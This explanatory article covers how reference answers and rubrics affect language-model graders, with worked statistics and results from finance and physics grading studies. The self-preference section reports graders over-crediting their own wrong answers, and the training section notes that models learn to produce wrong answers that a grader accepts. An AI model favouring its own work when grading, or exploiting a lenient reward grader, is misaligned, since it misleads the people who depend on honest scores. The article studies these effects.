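# Reference answers and rubrics in automated grading by language models

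## How language models grade and what they can be given

In automated grading by language models, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, scores answers written by students or other AI systems. Research papers call such a model a judge, an autorater or an autograder; "grader" covers all of these. Earlier scoring programs depended on a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the quality of translations and summaries, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) observes that such counts often miss finer points of meaning. A language model can score an answer without a reference answer or written criteria, so researchers can measure what these add.

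### What goes in and what comes out

Gu and colleagues write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the answer to be graded, C is the rest of the prompt, ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is the resulting evaluation. A reference answer or rubric is part of C, so supplying one changes the text the model reads but not the model itself.

A language model can grade answers one at a time, in pairs or in lists. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of output: a score for each answer, a ranking, or a selection of the best. Some graders also return a reason for the score or advice to the writer. In exam marking, the grader usually receives one answer and returns one number.

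In an invented physics question worth three marks, students must find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg trolley after it accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds. A student writes: "Speed = 3 × 4 = 12 m/s. Kinetic energy = ½ × 2 × 12 = 12 J." The speed is right, but the student forgot to square it, and the correct energy is 144 J. The four prompts below all contain the question, the student's answer and an instruction to return a whole number from 0 to 3, but differ in what else they contain.

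| Prompt | Additional text |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| With a reference answer | "Correct answer: speed = 3 × 4 = 12 m/s; kinetic energy = ½ × 2 × 12² = 144 J." |
| With a rubric | "1 mark for a speed of 12 m/s. 1 mark for correct substitution into ½mv². 1 mark for 144 J, with the unit." |
| With graded examples | "Answer: 'v = 12 m/s.' Human score: 1. Answer: 'v = 12, so ½ × 2 × 12² = 144.' Human score: 2." |

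In blind grading, the model has to solve the problem from its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) and then decide how many marks a correct speed earns. If it skips the calculation, it may accept the student's 12 J as plausible and award full marks. With a reference answer of 144 J, it can mark 12 J wrong without solving the problem. But the reference doesn't settle partial credit, so a strict grader could give this student 0 and a lenient one 2 without either contradicting it.

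The rubric settles that point, so the student earns the mark for the speed and loses the other two. A rubric that allots points to particular steps of one problem is called a marking scheme, and this one also contains the correct answer. A general rubric ("full marks for a sound method and a correct result, partial marks for a sound method with slips") would work for any calculation question, but the grader would have to calculate the 144 J. The graded examples are less direct, because they show how severely the human graders marked two other answers and the model has to infer the rule. Li and colleagues group references and rubrics under "rule augmentation" and call the use of human-graded examples "demonstration".

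Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and distinguishes three forms. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgement, an analytic rubric asks for a score on each of several qualities (organisation, accuracy, style), and an atomic rubric breaks the task into statements that are either true or false of the answer. The trolley scheme is close to an atomic rubric.

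### Where people use such graders

Schools and universities are the obvious setting for automated grading. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) lists university courses, online education and compliance checks among the places where short answers need marking. For longer work, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a prompt for Estonian ninth-grade exam essays that contains the official task and the rubric. The researchers submitted each essay nine times, once for each rubric category, and the model returned a short reason and a score each time. Regulation limits how far schools can rely on such grading. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) note that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, holds that AI may not be the sole means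 of awarding marks, and that the European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk.

AI developers use the same method on their own systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and one with free-text answers needs a grader. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember what happened earlier in a long task, uses a language model as the grader. So does *BLUEX v2* (2026), whose open-ended questions come from Brazilian university entrance exams.

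Graders also supply rewards in training. The model being trained writes an answer, a grader scores it against each criterion of a rubric, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual form of the reward as a weighted sum, r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Grading errors do more harm here than in a benchmark, because if a grader regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to produce it.

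### The gain, and agreement on right and wrong

The *gain* from a reference answer or a rubric is the change in agreement with human graders when the same model regrades the same answers with that extra information in the prompt:

gain = agreement with the information − agreement when blind

To isolate the effect of giving the grader a reference answer or rubric, a comparison must keep the model, the answers and the human scores the same. Ideally the instructions stay the same too, but they often change. In the prompts that Yeadon and colleagues print, the version with a worked solution also tells the grader to be strict about what earns credit, while the version without the solution does not. Their comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the solution and the added strictness.

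"Agreement" can mean several things. Where the grader only accepts or rejects, the simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which it and the humans concur. That figure flatters a lenient grader whenever most answers are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each accepted its usual share of answers but picked them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means full agreement. Balanced accuracy also accounts for chance. It averages the share of faulty answers that the grader flags and the share of sound answers that it does not flag, so chance level is 0.5.

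Suppose humans accept 60 of 100 answers. A blind grader accepts 55 of those 60 and 25 of the 40 that humans reject. With a reference answer, it accepts 54 of the 60 and 4 of the 40. The last row of the table shows a grader that accepts everything.

| Grader | Accepts, of 60 good | Accepts, of 40 wrong | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 55 | 25 | 70% | 0.32 | 0.65 |
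| With reference answer | 54 | 4 | 90% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |

The blind grader agrees with the humans on 55 acceptances and 15 rejections, or 70% of the answers. It accepts 80 answers in all and the humans accept 60, so chance would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), about 0.32. With the reference, the grader accepts 58 answers, so chance agreement is 0.58 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.516, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516), about 0.79.

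All of this gain comes from wrong answers that the grader no longer accepts. Over-crediting, which is giving an answer more credit than the humans gave it, falls from 25 cases to 4, while under-crediting rises from 5 to 6. A single agreement figure does not show this difference. A teacher would want to know it, because correcting 21 over-credited answers does not help the one extra student who loses a deserved mark.

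Raw agreement percentages can mislead badly on real data as well. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 graders on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and finds that a reported "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But kappa depends on the mix of good and wrong answers. The grader with the reference errs on one good answer in ten and one wrong answer in ten. On a batch in which humans accept 90 of 100 answers, it still agrees with them 90% of the time and its balanced accuracy is still 0.90, but its kappa drops from 0.79 to 0.59. Kappas from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare.

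Disagreement between human graders limits how high any of these figures can sensibly go. In BLUEX v2, the model grader reached a kappa of 0.69 with one human reviewer and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.82 between the two reviewers.

### Low error and correct ranking

Marks out of 20 or 100 need other measures, because a grader that gives 14 where the human gave 15 has nearly agreed. Three such measures are common.

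- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, whichever way the grader erred. Fractional MAE divides it by the marks available, so that a three-mark question and a ten-mark question can share a scale.
- Rank-order agreement is how far the grader and the humans put the answers in the same order of quality. Spearman's correlation measures it, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exact reverse).
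- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is a version of kappa for ordered scores. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the average squared difference between the two sets of scores and E is the average that would remain if one set were dealt out to the answers at random. Squaring makes one error of four marks count as much as sixteen errors of one mark.

A grader can match the mean and spread of human marks while ranking the essays in the opposite order. Yeadon and colleagues imagine five essays with human marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a grader that returns the same five marks in reverse order. They also imagine one grader that gives every essay the average mark and another that takes five marks off each essay.

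| Grader | Marks given | MAE | Spearman | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.4 | undefined | 0 |
| Reversed | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 4.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Five marks too harsh | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.39 |

The grader with the lowest MAE of the three gives all five essays the same mark. Spearman's correlation is undefined for it because equal marks give no ranking. The grader with the highest MAE ranks the essays perfectly, and its error is the easiest to correct, by adding five marks to every score. The effect is stronger when human marks are close together, as essay marks often are, because the average is then close to all of them. A low error is therefore good evidence that a grader works well only alongside a measure of ranking.

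A high rank correlation can also mislead. The statistics appendix of *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, points out that a consistently strict grader can correlate highly with human marks and still be far from the human scale. German law exams have a pass mark, so a grader that is five marks too harsh fails people who should pass, even if it ranks them well. *BenGER* therefore reports correlations, MAE and a kappa for pass or fail. The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. A correct ranking is enough for a prize committee, but an exam board also needs correct pass or fail decisions.

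Graded examples need particular caution here because a model can learn from them what marks humans tend to give. If it learned only this, its results would move towards the first row of the table, with a lower MAE but no improvement in its ability to rank.

### The shared-standard problem

Even a gain on every measure has two possible explanations. The extra information may have helped the model recognize good answers, or the human graders may have used the same reference answer or rubric. In the second case, part of the gain shows only that the model and the graders now apply the same standard.

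Giving a language model the reference answer can raise its agreement with human graders while making its judgement worse. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Bolivia and a student writes "Sucre". Sucre is the constitutional capital and La Paz is the seat of government, so a fair grader would accept either. But the reference answer is "La Paz", and the human graders follow it and mark the student wrong. A model that knows about Bolivia and grades without the reference accepts "Sucre", so it disagrees with the humans. If it is given the reference, it rejects "Sucre" and agrees with them.

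Human markers commonly have the reference answer or rubric in front of them when they check a model's grading. For AMA-Bench, annotators labelled 300 answers with the reference answer in view. The reviewers for BLUEX v2 applied the same yes-or-no rubric as the model. Yeadon and colleagues gave the human markers of their school and textbook questions the question and the reference answer but withheld the official marking schemes, so that humans and models would work from the same information. Giving both the same information makes the comparison fair. When a model grades without the reference, however, some of its disagreement with the humans may arise only because they had the reference.

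How much this matters depends on the question. A competent physicist would get 144 J for the trolley question without a reference, so the shared reference adds little that human graders couldn't work out themselves. For essays, however, someone has to choose the standard. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored essays by Korean students and by language models on one 100-point rubric. The models' essays scored higher overall, mainly because of formal features and organisation, while the students' essays had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing. Different weights could have narrowed or reversed the lead. A grader given this rubric would apply the same weights, and would therefore agree more closely with these readers.

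In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use measurement theory to explain the general objection. Agreement with human scores is a form of *convergent validity*, in which people trust a new measure because it correlates with one they already accept. This reasoning fails if the accepted measure is itself poor, and they argue that human evaluations of AI-written text often are, with vague instructions and criteria that change from study to study. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) similarly cautions that, in its own results on student responses in economics and medicine, a change in agreement does not show whether the models judge better or worse.

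Some direct evidence suggests that a standard can be made clearer without improving judgement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five graders disagreed most. On news summaries, the graders then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change.

None of this is a problem for some purposes, such as when an exam board wants every marker to apply its marking scheme. But the gain doesn't prove that the model has become a better judge of quality. Agreement with scores from people who never saw the reference or the rubric would be stronger evidence. Another check is to give the grader a deliberately wrong reference and see whether it still accepts correct answers.

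## Business and mathematics questions the grader cannot answer itself

Researchers began giving language models reference answers because the models graded mathematics badly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers, written by two weaker models, to ten mathematics questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 gradings. Lack of ability was only part of the cause, since the wrong answers in the grading prompt misled GPT-4 on an elementary problem it could solve alone.

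The researchers tried two remedies. When the prompt told GPT-4 to work out its own solution before grading, it accepted a wrong answer in 6 of the 20 gradings. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate step, without seeing the answers, and the grading prompt included that solution as a reference, it accepted a wrong answer in 3. Twenty gradings are too few to show that the second remedy works better than the first, but both counts are well below the original 14.

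A reference answer that the grader writes itself should help only where the grader can solve the problem. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark with objectively checkable answers, raised the worry that a model that struggles to solve a hard question will also struggle to judge other answers to it. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 Turbo graded answers to competition mathematics and logic puzzles without reference answers, and the researchers considered its error rates far too high. They added that a prompt written for such problems might do better.

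Two years after MT-Bench appeared, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the references that it supplies for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. GPT-4 had written them, and 15 were wrong or inconsistent, which here means a correct final answer with invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference uses the right formula:

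area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

The middle term is (−1)(3 − 0) = −3 and the last is 3(0 − 1) = −3, so the area is ½ × 6 = 3. The reference has +3 for the middle term, so the two terms cancel, giving an area of 0 and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line. A grader that relies on this reference will reject the correct answer.

### Finance questions with expert answers

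To find out what a correct reference adds, Krumdick and colleagues needed questions that language models often get wrong and references that people had checked. Finance professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with full worked answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. In one, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the task is to show the effect on its 2023 accounts. The reference spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, charges nine months of it ($7,875) to 2023, and records the $4,875 not yet paid as an accrued expense. A response that charged only the $3,000 payment to 2023 would be wrong, even though it would look tidy.

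Six models answered these questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, whose reference answers the researchers had corrected. Three annotators labelled each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or "not sure". They could see the human-written reference and could look things up, but not with a chatbot. They marked a response incorrect if any part of it was wrong.

All three annotators agreed on whether a response was correct in 54% of cases. *No Free Labels* excludes the 14% of responses on which they reached no consensus or mostly chose "not sure". In the released labels, all three accepted GPT-4o's explanation of how a standard pricing model gives a stock's expected return, but on its answer to a follow-up question about types of pension plan, one chose "correct" and two chose "not sure". The results below therefore cover the clearer cases, on which graders probably do better than they would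 on the full set.

Five of the six models then served as graders: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B, all released in 2024. In single grading, the model labelled one response correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it chose the more correct of two responses, exactly one of which the annotators had accepted. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. They took the majority verdict of five runs for every judgement.

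The graders worked either blind or with one of four references: the model's own answer, the human-written answer, a version of the human answer that someone had edited to make it wrong, or an answer to a different question. The prompt with a reference also told the grader that the reference was always correct, so a comparison with blind grading changes the instructions as well as the information. Comparisons between references change only the text of the reference.

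### Agreement where the grader's own answer was right or wrong

Each grader had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate those it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the pairwise kappas from the paper's April 2026 revision, which differ from those in the first version. The last column is the kappa with a human reference minus the blind kappa.

| Grader | Its own answer | Blind | Own answer as reference | Human reference | Gain |
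|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
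| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

GPT-4o graded well without a reference on questions it had answered correctly, and a human reference made it somewhat better. On questions it had got wrong, its kappa without a reference was only 0.30 (±0.09). Using its own wrong answer as the reference seems to have lowered this to 0.16 (±0.08), although the ranges overlap. The human reference raised it to 0.83. Phi-4 graded the questions it had got wrong no better than chance until it received the human reference.

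A good reference can also make up for a much weaker grader. In single grading over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five graders whose size is public, reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 with its own. In pairwise grading, the two were nearly equal on F1, another measure of agreement with the annotators. Qwen scored 0.85 with human references, and GPT-4o scored 0.86 with its own.

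### The solve-then-compare explanation

The trolley question suggests that the split is so wide because a grader without a reference has to solve the problem itself before comparing answers.

This explanation makes a prediction that a little algebra brings out. Let *a* be the share of questions that the grader can solve, *c* its agreement with the experts when it compares responses with a correct solution, and *w* its agreement when it compares them with a wrong one. Agreement here is the plain percentage, because kappas don't average in this way. With a correct reference, agreement is *c*. A blind grader uses its own solution, so its agreement is *ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*. Subtracting gives:

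gain = (1 − *a*)(*c* − *w*)

Suppose *c* is 95% and *w* is 55%. A grader that can solve half the questions gains 20 percentage points from a reference answer, and one that can solve 90% of them gains 4. The gain should therefore come mostly from questions the grader gets wrong, and it should shrink as graders get better at answering the questions.

The pairwise results mostly support the first of these predictions. For four of the five graders, the gain was about three to four times as large on questions they had got wrong as on questions they had got right. Yi's two gains were nearly equal (0.43 and 0.46), but in single grading it too gained far more on questions it had got wrong (0.47 against 0.20).

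With human references, GPT-4o and Llama graded the questions they could not answer nearly as well as the ones they could, so most of the difficulty must have been in finding the answer. If those questions were harder to grade for another reason, such as long or confusing responses, a reference would not have helped much. Qwen and Yi still had a wider gap, which suggests that smaller or weaker models have more trouble comparing a response with the reference when the material is difficult.

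The evidence for shrinking gains across graders is weaker. The next table compares the share of all 200 questions each model answered correctly with its overall gain in single grading. The researchers ran the single-grading experiment twice, using a different wording of the grading prompt each time.

| Grader | Questions answered correctly | Gain, first wording | Gain, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
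| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.5% | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 42% | 0.25 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly and gained the least from a reference under both wordings. Yi answered the fewest correctly and gained the most under the second wording, but under the first it gained almost as little as GPT-4o. This difference came entirely from Yi's blind grading, where its kappa was 0.38 with the first wording and 0.22 with the second. With a human reference, its kappa was 0.63 under both. Five graders are too few to establish a trend, and the formula wrongly assumes that *c* is the same for all of them. Weak graders have more room to improve with a reference, but they are also worse at using one.

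If the explanation is right, newer models should gain less than these five on the same 200 questions because they can answer more of them. They should still gain on questions they find hard, which are the questions developers need to test the strongest models.

In pairwise grading, the gain ran from 0.13 to 0.46 even on questions that the grader had answered correctly, where the simplest form of the explanation predicts no gain. Part of the reason may be that a model which can solve a problem doesn't always do so when someone else's answer is already in the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues saw in GPT-4. The results with self-written references support this. When Phi-4 was given its own correct answer, its pairwise kappa on such questions rose from 0.67 to 0.88, nearly as high as with the human reference. In single grading, however, self-written references gave small gains at best on these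 questions, and Llama's kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.54.

### Which references help

Human-written references might help because they are correct, or because of something else, such as their style or layout. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, since they had an expert-verified, model-written reference for each. The kappas below cover all five graders together.

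| Reference | All these questions | Grader's own answer right | Grader's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's, verified | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| From another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Slightly wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

(An overall kappa can be higher than both of its parts, as in the fourth row, because kappa depends on the mix of good and bad responses.)

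Verified answers from GPT-4o did about as well as human-written ones, and the margins of error overlap. This is the most useful of the controls for anyone who runs such a grader, because checking a model's answer can take less work than writing one from scratch. The answers still need to be checked, because GPT-4o got almost a third of the finance questions wrong, and those errors would otherwise have carried into the grading.

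A reference from another question did little harm overall, leaving agreement close to the blind level. It came with the same instructions as the real references, including the assurance that it was correct, so the instructions alone can't explain the gain from real references. The unrelated reference may have hurt on questions that the graders had got wrong, but the margins of error overlap there too.

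Slightly wrong references were worse than none. The graders mostly followed the prompt and rejected correct responses that disagreed with the reference. The harm was concentrated in questions they could answer, where kappa dropped from 0.56 to 0.22, because their accuracy on the others was already low. When a grader did accept a correct response despite a wrong reference, it had usually misread the two as agreeing. Only GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. When a reference swapped the definitions of annuities and American individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct response. Yeadon and colleagues tested false solutions in physics marking, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that scores become unreliable when a reference conflicts with the grader's own knowledge.

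Simpler programs gained much less from the same human references. Krumdick and colleagues had several of them pick the response in each pair that was more similar to the reference. The word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE reached kappas of 0.15 and 0.26. The best embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are, reached 0.35. The lowest kappa for any language model with a human reference was 0.56, for Yi on the questions it had got wrong. Similarity is a poor measure of correctness because a response can repeat nearly all of the reference and still get the key figure wrong. In the lease question, a response that accrues the full $7,875 instead of $4,875 would share almost every word with the correct one.

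Language models also make mistakes when comparing answers with a reference. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of three graders that were given the correct answers to mathematics problems. Gemma-2-27b wrongly accepted 15% of incorrect answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly accepted 4%, and GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10% of correct ones. All of these errors involved units. A reference that gives only a number doesn't specify whether an answer with a missing or different unit should count, and the graders apparently treated such answers differently.

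### How much of the gain comes from a shared standard

The shared-standard problem arises here too, because the guidelines required annotators to grade as if the reference were correct even when they noticed an error in it. For example, one of the published finance questions asks for the loan-to-value ratio of Class A of a structured security. The ordinary calculation divides Class A's $183.16 million by the appraised value of $550.75 million, which gives about 33%. The reference first subtracts from the appraised value a $20.35 million interest that the sponsor must keep, and arrives at about 35%. Under the guidelines, a response of 33% is incorrect, so a blind grader that accepts it disagrees with the annotators.

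The verified GPT-4o references offer a partial check on this, because the annotators never used them as the standard. Grading with them still raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.61, about two thirds of the gain from human references. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the grader and the annotators reading the same words. But the annotators had approved GPT-4o's answers by comparing them with the human ones, so both sets of references contain the same conclusions, including any disputable ones.

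### Self-preference

A model that grades its own work may favour it. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model graders and human judges gave to each model's answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 favoured its own by 25%, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The graders also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether models prefer their own answers.

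Krumdick and colleagues used expert labels to measure more directly whether graders favor their own responses. They compared how often a grader accepted its own incorrect responses with how often it accepted those of other models. On average, graders over-credited their own responses more than others', whatever reference they had. The difference was especially large when they graded without a reference or used their own answer as the reference. Human references reduced the difference and lowered both kinds of error overall.

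A model can favor its own wrong answers without recognizing or preferring its own writing. If it misunderstands a rule of accounting, it will make the same mistake when it answers a question and when it grades the answer. If its own answer also serves as the reference, the mistake appears in both, so the answer matches the reference. A correct reference would contradict the mistake, so it should reduce self-preference most on questions that the model gets wrong.

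*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) found no significant self-preference among graders given reference answers. The paper also found that a model could accurately judge responses to questions it had answered wrongly, and attributed both results to the reference. Krumdick and colleagues still found some difference with human references, so a correct reference appears to reduce self-preference but not always remove it.

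### Leniency without a reference

Language models that grade without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), models judged pairs of answers to mathematics problems without a reference. When both answers were correct, the models judged them correctly more than 95% of the time. When only one was correct, the best of eight models judged 80% of pairs correctly on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the worst judged 23% correctly. A grader that accepts most answers would produce this pattern.

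Ratings on a scale show something similar. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 models, including three trained as graders, rated responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and models often gave the same response a different rating when run again. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong when a grader sees them alone.

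The solve-then-compare explanation doesn't fully account for this leniency. A grader that solved each problem and got it wrong would reject correct responses that didn't match its solution, so it would be too harsh at least as often as too generous. Over-crediting suggests that blind graders often skip the solving, or let the response guide it, and accept responses that read well. GPT-4 did this in 2023 with mathematics that it could do. A reference then helps in two ways: it supplies an answer that the grader may be unable to work out, and it gives the grader something definite to check against when it would otherwise not have checked.

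Kranti and Vajjala (2026) find the same leniency in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first tested what their graders knew about a task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. In three languages, the graders tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference. In some settings, adding a reference reversed up to 85% of their decisions. Among the answers that humans had also graded, these reversals generally brought the models closer to the human verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala recommend that anyone planning to grade without references first run the grader on a sample of answers with them.

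## Physics papers marked with no solution, the right one and a false one

The finance questions in *No Free Labels* were hard for the models that graded them. Current models find school physics easy, so grading physics answers can test whether a solution still helps a grader that could have worked out the answer itself.

Yeadon and colleagues tested five models released in late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They used 350 questions from GCSE papers, which English pupils take at 16, 370 from A-level papers, which they take at 18, and 431 from university textbooks. Most questions were worth one or two marks. The answers came from GPT-3.5, a much older model, because current models get nearly all of these questions right and would have produced few wrong answers to mark. Three people marked each answer, and their majority vote became the human mark.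 By that measure, 652 of the 1,151 answers earned full marks.

Every model marked every answer with no solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. The researchers had DeepSeek make the false solutions by altering the correct ones. It changed a result by a factor of ten, flipped its sign, doubled it, replaced a zero with another number or swapped a multiple-choice letter. The models returned only a mark.

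### Error with each kind of solution

The table shows fractional MAE from the first version of the paper (March 2026). The averaged mark is the rounded mean of the five models' marks.

| Grader | Blind | Correct solution | False solution | Reduction with correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.135 | 0.086 | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.251 | 0.060 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.216 | 0.023 |
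| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.364 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.116 | 0.102 | 0.385 | 0.014 |
| Averaged mark | 0.131 | 0.085 | 0.317 | 0.046 |

The September revision changed these figures slightly. In it, the correct solution cuts Claude's error from 0.120 to 0.065 and the averaged mark's error from 0.127 to 0.083. A false solution raises the averaged mark's error to 0.316.

DeepSeek had the highest error in blind marking and improved most when given the solution. Gemini and Grok improved least, apparently for different reasons. Gemini had the lowest blind error, so it had the least room to improve. Grok had the second-lowest blind error, but with the solution it was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek, which suggests that it used the solution poorly.

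The human markers had an error of 0.051 on the same scale, lower than any model's. This comparison favours the human markers, because each of them helped to form the majority. If two markers accept a one-mark answer and the third rejects it, the three markers' average distance from the majority is 1/3, but the average distance between pairs of markers is 2/3. If every question carried one mark, an error of 0.051 would mean that two markers picked at random disagreed on about 10% of the answers. The gap between Claude with a solution and a typical human marker may therefore be smaller than the difference between their errors.

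Rank-order agreement also improved, from 0.85 to 0.89 for the averaged mark and from 0.72 to 0.82 for DeepSeek. But each answer belongs to a different question, so these correlations measure how well the graders tell good answers from bad ones across a whole set of papers, not whether they would rank a class of students correctly on one question.

The models also marked answers to 771 Durham University exam questions, but only without solutions, because the university does not release them. Their errors were 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 on the school and textbook questions. Most of the exam questions carried three to six marks, and error tended to rise with the marks available. The measured gain from providing a solution therefore applies to short questions, where the solution is often a single number. In a long derivation, a marker has more to check against the solution, but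 a correct answer can also differ from it in more ways.

### Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected

Giving the grader the solution reduced error only on answers that did not deserve full marks. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the averaged mark had an error of 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. A grader can err on such an answer only by giving too little credit, so the solution did not reduce under-crediting on these answers.

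With the solution, the average error on the 499 answers that were not fully correct fell by more than half, from about 0.19 to about 0.08. In blind marking, the errors on all 1,151 answers add up to 1,151 × 0.127 = 146, of which the fully correct answers contribute 652 × 0.079 = 52. That leaves 94 for the other 499, or about 0.19 each. The same calculation gives the figure for marking with the solution.

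Yeadon and colleagues also looked at answers where all five models differed from the human mark in the same way. Without a solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had given zero. With the solution, they did this for two answers. The number of answers that had full human marks but got zero from all five models rose from 9 to 12. That rise is too small to show that solutions cause under-crediting, but it is consistent with the result from the 652 correct answers.

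One of the 13 over-credited answers concerned a swimming pool 28.0 m long, 8.5 m wide and 1.8 m deep. The task was to find the total force on the bottom. GPT-3.5 multiplied the water pressure by the area:

1,000 × 9.8 × 1.8 = 17,640 N/m²

17,640 × 28.0 × 8.5 = 4.2 × 10⁶ N

The official answer is 2.8 × 10⁷ N, nearly seven times as much, because it includes the force of the air pressing down on the water. Air pressure is about 101,300 N/m², so the total pressure is 118,940 N/m², and multiplying this by the area of 238 m² gives 2.8 × 10⁷ N. GPT-3.5's calculation is correct for the force of the water alone. A grader with the solution can see that "total force" includes the air.

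Another problem is to find how much water a man evaporates if he eats 3,000 kilocalories and loses half of that energy through evaporation. The official answer is 2.59 kg, and GPT-3.5's was 2.76 kg. Half of 3,000 kilocalories is 6.28 million joules, so the official answer implies that each kilogram takes 2.42 million joules to evaporate, which is right for water near body temperature. GPT-3.5's answer implies 2.27 million, close to the value for boiling water. Here too, the solution specifies an assumption that the question leaves open.

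The human markers also had the solutions, so part of the gain on questions like these comes from the model and the markers following the same convention. But many of the 13 answers contained plainer mistakes that any competent marker would reject, such as a missing unit conversion or a result wrong by a factor of ten.

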